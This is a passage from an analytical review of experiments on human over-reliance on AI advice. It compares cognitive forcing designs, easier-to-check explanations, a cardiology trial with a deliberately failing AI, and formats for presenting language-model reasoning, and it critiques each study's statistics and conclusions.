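| Update (forcing) | The suggestion and explanation after giving their own answer, which they could then change |
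| Wait (forcing) | The suggestion and explanation after a 30-second delay |

The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, after the researchers excluded 49 others who mostly chose ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant saw two conditions, chosen at random from these six and three exploratory ones whose results aren't in the paper. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show whether answering first works better than waiting. The table combines these three designs into one group and the two that gave explanations immediately into another.

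| | No AI | Immediate explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best swap when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Made the AI's wrong swap | – | 30% | 26% |

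Forcing users to judge or check before they accepted the AI's suggestion cut over-reliance from 64% to 48% for the choice of ingredient. The drop for the complete swap, from 30% to 26%, was not significant. On meals the AI got wrong, people still did much worse with forcing than people who had no AI.

Forcing also failed to improve accuracy across all the meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the figures imply that on the rest people found the main source about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing. With forcing, people apparently rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly describes forcing as reducing over-reliance without increasing appropriate reliance. This trade-off makes sense where following wrong advice does far more harm than ignoring right advice.

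### Who disliked the forcing designs, and who gained

The evidence only partly supports the claim in the paper's abstract that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), but their trust in the AI (3.72 against 3.91) and their wish to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were not significantly lower. The rest of the evidence is that participants who trusted or liked a system less did better when the AI was wrong. This correlation could arise whatever the design, because someone who distrusts AI for any reason will give it a low rating and reject more of its suggestions.

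Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by their need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of complete swaps that were right from 2% to 11% in the high-scoring half. In the low-scoring half, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, and the increase was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between the groups. The gains in finding the carbohydrate source were much more equal, from 8% to 29% in the high-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the low-scoring half.

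With immediate explanations, the half of participants who scored higher on enjoying thinking chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the lower-scoring half. This fits poorly with the idea that people over-rely on AI because they are reluctant to think. Part of the reason for the gap is that the lower-scoring half made more mistakes of their own, and picking a different wrong ingredient doesn't count as relying on the AI.

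Delays may also be impractical in routine work. The fraud analysts in the 2022 experiment took about 51 seconds per order when they saw the model's score, so a 30-second wait could increase the time per order by more than half. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it would probably improve the decision, which requires a way to predict those cases.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the more basic objection that forcing designs still explain only the machine's recommendation. A doctor who has committed to a different diagnosis learns the reasons for the model's diagnosis but gets little help testing her own.

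### Making advice cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, see over-reliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of accepting the AI's advice, checking it or doing the task themselves against the likely reward of each. The researchers argue that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, judging an AI's estimate of the calories in each ingredient is about as hard as estimating the calories in the whole meal.

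An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an AI suggests the exit from a maze and is right 80% of the time. A right answer is worth 10 points to the user, so accepting every suggestion is worth 8 points on average. The effort of solving a maze subtracts 1 point if the maze is easy and 6 if it is hard. If the AI draws its path on the maze, the effort of checking it subtracts 0.5 points. If the AI describes the path in words, checking subtracts 1 point on an easy maze and 3 on a hard one. One time in five, the check reveals an error and the user also has to solve the maze.

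| What the user does | Easy maze | Hard maze | Hard maze, right answer worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the suggestion | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Solves the maze alone | 9 | 4 | 44 |
| Checks a drawn path | 9.3 | 8.3 | 48.3 |
| Checks a written path | 8.8 | 5.8 | 45.8 |

Users are already better off solving the easy maze alone than accepting the suggestion, so there is little over-reliance for an explanation to prevent. On the hard maze, the drawn path is the only explanation that makes engaging worth the effort. When a right answer is worth 50 points, accepting the suggestion unchecked is the worst option.

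In general, if the AI is right with probability $p$, a right answer is worth $V$, solving the task alone costs $a$ and checking costs $c$, then checking beats accepting when

$$(1-p)(V-a) > c$$

For the hard maze with a drawn path, the left side is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is more than 0.5. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the left side would fall to 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and the user would do better to stop checking. So a more accurate model gives people less reason to look for its remaining errors. The formula assumes that checking always reveals any error, but few real explanations make this possible.

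### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, and the simulated AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. When it was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn path or no explanation, on three sizes of maze | 340 | The path reduced over-reliance only on the largest mazes |
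| Drawn or written path | 340, half of them from the first experiment | Less over-reliance with the drawn path |
| How clearly the explanation showed the error | 286, all but 31 from the earlier experiments | No over-reliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Payment of 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer | 114 | Less over-reliance at 50 cents |
| How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | More for medium mazes than easy ones, and more for drawn paths than written ones |

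The results mostly fit the theory. Written paths were no better than a bare suggestion, and higher pay reduced over-reliance without any change to the design. The blue path eliminated over-reliance, but only 15 people saw it.

The results for medium mazes fit the theory less well. The researchers predicted that a drawn path would reduce over-reliance on these too, but found no clear reduction. They suggest that the mazes weren't hard enough. Yet in the last experiment, people gave up about 17 more credits, out of a possible 100, for a drawn path on a medium maze than on an easy one. They evidently valued the help, but the first experiment didn't clearly show that it helped them catch more errors. Also, because nobody measures the effort directly, the theory can fit many different results after the fact.

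A maze is also an unusually favourable case, because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. A SHAP chart can list the features behind a fraud score, but the analyst still has to find out whether the order is fraudulent. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites Fok and Weld, who argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help people and AI together do better than either alone, because they don't help people verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP may not show users whether a prediction is right, and that the explanations in their study were more reliable than those of real systems.

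### Where the two accounts disagree

If people over-rely on a model because they don't think, forcing them to think should help even when the explanation is no easier to check, and a clearer explanation alone should do little. If they over-rely because checking isn't worth the effort, easier checks or higher stakes should be enough. The maze experiments support the second account, since both changes reduced over-reliance without forcing people to think. But someone who isn't thinking might also notice a bright blue line running through a wall.

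The nutrition results don't settle which account is right, because Vasconcelos and colleagues can explain them by saying that forcing makes relying on the AI take more effort. An experiment that varied both forcing and the difficulty of checking would better distinguish the accounts, but neither team ran one.

A recent trial is hard to explain with either account. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (November 2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although 37.5% were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer before judging each sound. The other half judged first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Everyone had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in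 the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

Judging first did not help overall. In the last ten recordings, when the AI was always wrong, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Because there were only two possible answers, those who judged first agreed with the AI 48% of the time, and the others 35%. Some of those agreements were probably people's own mistakes. But the initial answers of people who judged first did not get worse as the AI failed, and seeing its advice made their final answers less accurate than their initial ones.

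These participants had already worked out their own answer to the case. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only 12.5% mentioned that the system had declined without being asked about changes. In terms of the maze example, their value of $p$ was far too high. Neither forced thinking nor easier checking corrects that belief unless the check gives a clear answer, and a heart sound has no sign of error as clear as a path crossing a wall in a maze.

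The trial is a limited test of explanations because the AI gave only its answer, along with pictures of the sound, and the researchers deliberately mismatched the pictures and the sound in the last ten recordings. Each group had 24 people, so the surprising advantage of seeing the AI's answer first needs to be replicated. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that forming an independent opinion first will protect patients from a failing system.

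### Other recent tests of forcing

Forcing has had mixed results elsewhere. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which people saw only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest. In one, 264 people tried to find the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. In both tasks, as in the mazes, people could often check an answer themselves.

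*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested forcing on 150 people who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut the share of decisions that followed the chatbot from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, there was no detectable reduction. The paper suggests that writing may have used up attention people needed for judging the chatbot's message, but it didn't measure attention. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

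Making checks easier may not be enough. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who copy one another. Easier checks did not reduce the harm from over-reliance, because the simulated users still followed colleagues who accepted advice unchecked. When colleagues could see the checks, almost everyone checked. These predictions aren't based on data from real workplaces, but they point to an influence of colleagues that experiments on people working alone can't detect.

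### Linking scores to the patient's record

Neither more thought nor easier checks will help a user who misreads the display, as many data scientists did with SHAP plots. One remedy is visual linking, in which selecting a score shows the data behind it. A doctor who clicks on the bar for blood pressure would see the patient's readings and could notice a typing error or an old measurement. In the census exercise, a link from the age score to the individual records could have shown that many high earners had exactly the same age. Linking makes the input easier to check, but it can't show whether the model gave that input the right weight.

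Most of the evidence for such displays is opinion. In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers and extracted 12 recurring designs for combining and exploring medical information. One example shows a patient's data beside those of comparable patients. They interviewed 12 healthcare professionals about the designs and had 14 interface designers use them to sketch new screens. The interface designers found them helpful, but no one used the new screens to make a diagnosis.

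For each range of a feature's values, *XALIGN* shows the average importance scores from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, and the number of the model's decision rules that involve that range. On a German credit dataset, the three methods agreed about the effect of an applicant's other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite effect. The scores could still be right, because even a large number of rules may cover very few applicants. The three experts who tried the tool agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but the evaluation didn't test whether they rejected wrong predictions.

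### A dashboard and a conversational assistant

In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (October 2026) compared two ways to explore the same heart disease model. A dashboard presented explanations in tabs and charts, while an assistant let people ask for them in ordinary language. Both offered SHAP scores, changes that would reverse a prediction, and a way to edit a patient's details and see the effect. Ten people took part, but the researchers discarded five submissions that showed signs of AI assistance or other cheating. The remaining five participants were healthcare students and professionals, three of whom also gave interviews.

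The assistant and the dashboard differed most clearly on a question about which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five participants gave the right feature with the assistant, while all five named the feature that mattered most to the model overall when they used the dashboard. The dashboard showed the scores for the patient and for the whole model side by side, and two participants said they couldn't tell which scores the question meant. The assistant answered about the patient they had named. The question tested whether participants read the explanation correctly, not what they thought of it, but very few people took part.

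Participants typically rated the assistant two points higher out of five for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, but no higher for trust. One participant mistook the language model that ran the chat for the model that predicted heart disease. All three interviewees wanted the two tools combined.

Several complaints had little to do with the explanation methods. The dataset uses labels such as "trestbps" for resting blood pressure, and participants asked for plain-language notes on abbreviations, with units and normal ranges beside the values. Cholesterol appeared in milligrams per decilitre, while Estonian doctors use millimoles per litre, so they had to convert a reading of 240 to about 6.2 to interpret it. These suggested changes are sensible and easy to make, but the study did not test whether they prevent mistakes.

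Barbu and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which 63 surgeons and physicians rated clinician-friendly formats higher than raw SHAP plots for acceptance, trust and usability, though greater acceptance is an improvement only when the prediction is right.

To prevent invented explanations, the assistant's language model only chooses which calculation to run and for which patient. It doesn't receive the result, which the software displays through fixed templates, so it can't misreport a score. It can still choose the wrong calculation, however. On 343 test requests, the language model used in the study chose the right calculation and details 86.9% of the time, but it correctly handled only 2 of the 15 requests that conflicted with the earlier conversation. When a request didn't specify a patient, two of the other language models tested sometimes picked patient 0 or 1 without a warning.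 A doctor could then receive an accurate explanation of another patient's prediction. The assistant displays the patient number with each calculation, so the doctor can catch the mistake by checking it.

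## Formats for showing a language model's reasoning

Most chatbots, unlike Barbu and colleagues' assistant, write out their own reasoning, and users judge from it whether the answer is right. The form of that reasoning may affect how many wrong answers people catch, whether or not the reasoning is faithful. Four recent experiments compared forms such as plain text, diagrams, summaries and arguments on both sides.

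### Plain text and interactive displays

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates each received ten worked solutions to school arithmetic problems. They decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step. The errors were of nine types, including a missing step and a wrong unit conversion.

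Each participant used one of four formats. The plain version explains the solution in paragraphs. The other three are interactive, and they keep the problem and a list of its numbers in view and give each quantity its own colour throughout. Interactive text shows one step at a time, with buttons to move back and forth. For a problem that asks for the area of a bathroom floor 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, the code-like version calculates the width and length line by line, as a program would. The graph draws each quantity as a box, with arrows from "10 tiles" and "6 inches" to the width they produce.

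| | Plain text | Interactive text | Interactive code | Interactive graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the solution correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Named the faulty step | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

Every interactive format was significantly better than plain text on the first two measures. The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, so the features they share may matter more than the graph does. For example, a wrongly copied number is easier to spot when the correct one is visible in the same colour. But the experiment tested these features only in combination.

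The accuracy scores have a serious weakness, because nine of the ten solutions each participant judged were wrong. Someone who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than any group. A format would seem to help even if it only made people more suspicious. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio to cover all nine error types without tiring people, since a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions.

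Naming the faulty step is a better test. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. The interactive formats' lead was larger on this test, at 13 to 19 percentage points. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time, which is very unlikely to be correct for all three.

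Participants rated only the format they had used. Graph users were the most satisfied overall, interactive text users were the most eager to study with their format again, and plain text scored lowest on both questions.

### Arguments for and against an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted problems that people could follow but mostly could not solve, unlike school arithmetic, which undergraduates can solve without help. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and recruited 125 high school graduates online. Each participant judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

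The participants were split into five groups of 25. One saw only the answer, one also saw the model's full reasoning, and one saw a short summary of that reasoning. The other two groups saw an explanation that a different model wrote afterwards. For one group, it gave only reasons why the answer was correct. For the other, it gave reasons why the answer might be correct, followed by reasons why it might be incorrect.

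| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Called the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | – |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

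In a study by Palod and colleagues, full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as two-sided arguments did. With either format, people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 21 points, compared with 6 points when they saw only the answer. People who saw full reasoning accepted wrong answers as often as those who saw only the answer, but accepted many more right ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference, and that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures don't support this for full reasoning.

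The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was also highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for full reasoning and 40.9% for two-sided arguments.

The firmest result is that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided argument as with arguments on both sides (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). Two-sided arguments did not differ significantly from the other three conditions on this measure. Two-sided arguments improved overall accuracy compared with the answer alone in an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and problems. The unadjusted gain was 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

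An example shows what the two-sided format gave readers. One question asks for the value of

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

The model's answer, $\pi^2/4 - 2$, is right. The argument for it works through the calculation. The solution contains no mistakes, so the argument against it lists only mistakes that someone could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for an intermediate result, which would lead to $\pi^2/4 + 2$.

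Adding the case against an answer cut acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6, which suggests that these doubts, though vague, did more than make people equally cautious about everything. The objections may have been more specific when there was a real mistake to point to, though the paper doesn't analyse their content.

### Users who could solve the problem and users who could not

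Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it given time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often each group then correctly judged the model's answer.

| Shown with the answer | Knew it | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full reasoning | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
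| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

When people who knew the solution saw a summary, 21.4% of the answers they accepted were wrong, the lowest figure for any format. For people who might have solved the problem given time, the summary was the least useful explanation, and 44.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

One possible reason is that the summary of the integral problem leaves out the working. It names the method and then gives the result "after performing the necessary calculations". A reader who knows the method can fill in the missing work, but one who only half remembers it has no steps to check.

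This account doesn't explain the last column, where people who couldn't solve the problem did about as well with the summary as with two-sided arguments, and slightly better with full reasoning. So the paper's advice to give two-sided arguments to people who are unsure of the solution fits only the middle group.

The differences in the first column may also rest on very few responses. For example, 19 out of 24 responses would give the reported 79.2%, and 3 out of 14 would give the 21.4%. The paper reports no significance tests for these subgroups.

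### Shape puzzles and law school questions

The best format may also depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people choose which of eight panels completed a grid of abstract shapes, and answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time on both tasks, and the researchers measured how often people corrected its wrong answers (error recovery).

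On the shape puzzles, people recovered from 16.2% of the errors when they saw a written explanation and 37.5% when they saw the probability that the AI gave to each panel. The paper's first version, from April 2026, described a "persuasion paradox" in which explanations make people more confident without making them more accurate. The more cautious revision of November 2026 reports that the differences in error recovery were not statistically significant (p = .055) and that no format was significantly more accurate than the AI's answer alone. It mainly concludes that different tasks need different kinds of support.

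A p-value of .055 doesn't show that the formats work equally well. The probability group had 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers. If the explanation group was the same size, the two rates correspond to 30 and 13 corrections out of 80. The gap is large, but it comes from a small number of people, some of whom may trust AI more than others.

The comparison has another problem, which more participants would not have fixed. The explanation group saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probability group saw answers from DCNet, a different kind of network. The two groups also saw different selections of puzzles. One system's mistakes may have been easier to notice.

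The law school questions gave the opposite result. People who read ChatGPT's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its errors and were significantly more accurate than every other group. Only they scored higher than the AI's 60%, and they also rated their format highest for clarity. Probabilities helped little because ChatGPT usually gave its choice a very high probability, whether it was right or wrong. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery on these questions, so one of the two may be a misprint.

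Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal arguments, but that readers have to turn sentences back into pictures for the shape puzzles. ChatGPT's explanations for the law school questions also included a sentence or two about each of the four options, while the shape explanations defended only the AI's choice. Someone who doubted the AI on a law school question could therefore read about the alternatives, much as with Palod and colleagues' two-sided arguments.

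Explanations written by people did worse than ChatGPT's on the law school questions, even though the collection they came from also covered the wrong options. If participants saw all the explanations, covering every option can't fully explain ChatGPT's advantage.

The researchers also used the probability group's answers to calculate the accuracy of a rule that took DCNet's answer whenever its first choice led its second by more than 10 percentage points, and the person's answer otherwise. On the shape puzzles, this rule was more accurate than people using any of the formats, but the researchers did not test it in a separate trial.

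### Six ways of laying out the same solution

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested a wider range of formats on 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that it got right every time, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Participants saw all six formats and picked the faulty step or "no error". At the end, they chose the format they found most helpful overall.

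| Format | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 15 of 26 |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 21 of 24 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0% | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 30 of 46 |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 12 of 24 |
| A series of sub-questions | 22% | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 19 of 26 |
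| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 12 of 27 |

The remaining 10% saw no difference between the formats. The last column counts everyone who saw a faulty solution. The paper reports higher rates, such as 95.5% for step-by-step solutions, because it leaves out people who didn't pick a step.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats with more structure but check answers better with simple steps. The evidence on preference is weak, since the plan got 13 votes and the step-by-step solution got 11. The difference in false-alarm rates, 2 in 26 for the step-by-step format and 5 in 24 for the sub-question format, is no stronger as evidence. If the two formats were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

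The difference in locating errors is more convincing, at least between the step-by-step format (21 of 24) and the plan (12 of 24). Sub-questions also did fairly well, so structure in general doesn't seem to be the problem. A plan or template adds text before the calculation, which might distract people from the faulty step.

However, the planted errors may not have been equally obvious. Of the participants who found the right step, 10 of 21 correctly identified the kind of error with the step-by-step format, but none of 12 did with the plan. The factual problems had planted errors in only two of the formats, sub-questions and templates.

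On average, participants leaned towards verifying the reasoning in all six formats, although the paper also warns that people trusted the preferred formats without wanting to verify them. The plan had the highest average, 2.64 on a five-point scale where 2 meant that a participant would probably verify the reasoning and 3 meant "not sure".

### Preference and error detection

| Experiment | Share of answers or solutions that were wrong | Best for catching errors | Best liked |
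|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 90% | Graph | Graph, or interactive text for future study |
| Palod and colleagues | 50% | Arguments for and against | Argument for |
| Cohen and colleagues, shapes | 40% | Probabilities, but not significantly | Probabilities rated above explanations |
| Cohen and colleagues, law school questions | 40% | ChatGPT's explanations | ChatGPT's explanations |
| Lim and colleagues | 43% | Step by step | Plan, by two votes |

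People's preference for a format sometimes matches how well it helps them detect errors and sometimes doesn't, so a designer can't use one to predict the other. The conflict is clearest for the one-sided argument, which led people to accept the most wrong answers even though 83% of responses rated it helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. A different model wrote the argument afterwards, so it could not have been a record of how the first model reached its answer.

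Ordinary step-by-step reasoning came last in Zhou and colleagues' experiment and first in Lim and colleagues'. Zhou and colleagues presented it in paragraphs, whereas Lim and colleagues divided every format into numbered steps, so both results are consistent with a benefit from short, separate steps.

The effect of highlighting is less clear. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but also made wrong answers persuasive. Zhou and colleagues' coloured displays helped people find errors, but participants had to name a faulty step, which may have made them search more carefully. Participants also saw too few correct solutions for the study to show whether the displays affected how they judged those solutions.

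### Does a format help because readers can check it?

One explanation for these results is that a format helps readers when it lets them verify a step and harms them when it only sounds complete. The coloured numbers, which readers could compare with the problem, and the one-sided argument both fit this idea. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), six participants who had accepted an AI agent's wrong results said the process had seemed reasonable.

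Other results fit less well. Explanations did not help people with shape puzzles, even though people can check a rule by looking at the grid. Turning words into pictures may have taken too much effort. Full reasoning also helped people who said they couldn't solve the exam problem, though they presumably couldn't verify much of it.

Readers who saw the full reasoning may have used how hard it was to follow as evidence about the answer. When they called the reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Reasoning that is hard to follow may be a sign that the problem was hard for the model, and replacing it with a tidy summary or a confident argument written afterwards could hide that sign.

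The evidence of harm is also limited. One-sided arguments were worse than two-sided ones, but people who saw one-sided arguments accepted wrong answers only 4 points more often than people who saw no explanation, a difference well within what chance could produce.

Even a well-designed format may not give readers what they need to verify a step. Numbering the steps makes a factual claim easier to find, but the reader still needs a source to check it against. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people diagnosing a model's reasoning searched the web and relied on their own knowledge. They also complained that the reasoning was too long and that self-corrections made it hard to follow.

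None of the four experiments measured how easily readers could verify each step, so they can't settle the question. A direct test would give people the same wrong answers with explanations of equal length and fluency, and vary only whether they could check the faulty step against the problem.

All four experiments also used far more errors than most users would encounter. If a model gave 95 correct answers out of 100, a reader with the false-alarm rates that Lim and colleagues measured would wrongly reject about 20 correct answers with sub-questions and about 7 with step-by-step reasoning, while only 5 answers would be wrong. Their counts are too small for these exact numbers to be reliable, but false alarms would clearly take up much of the reader's time.
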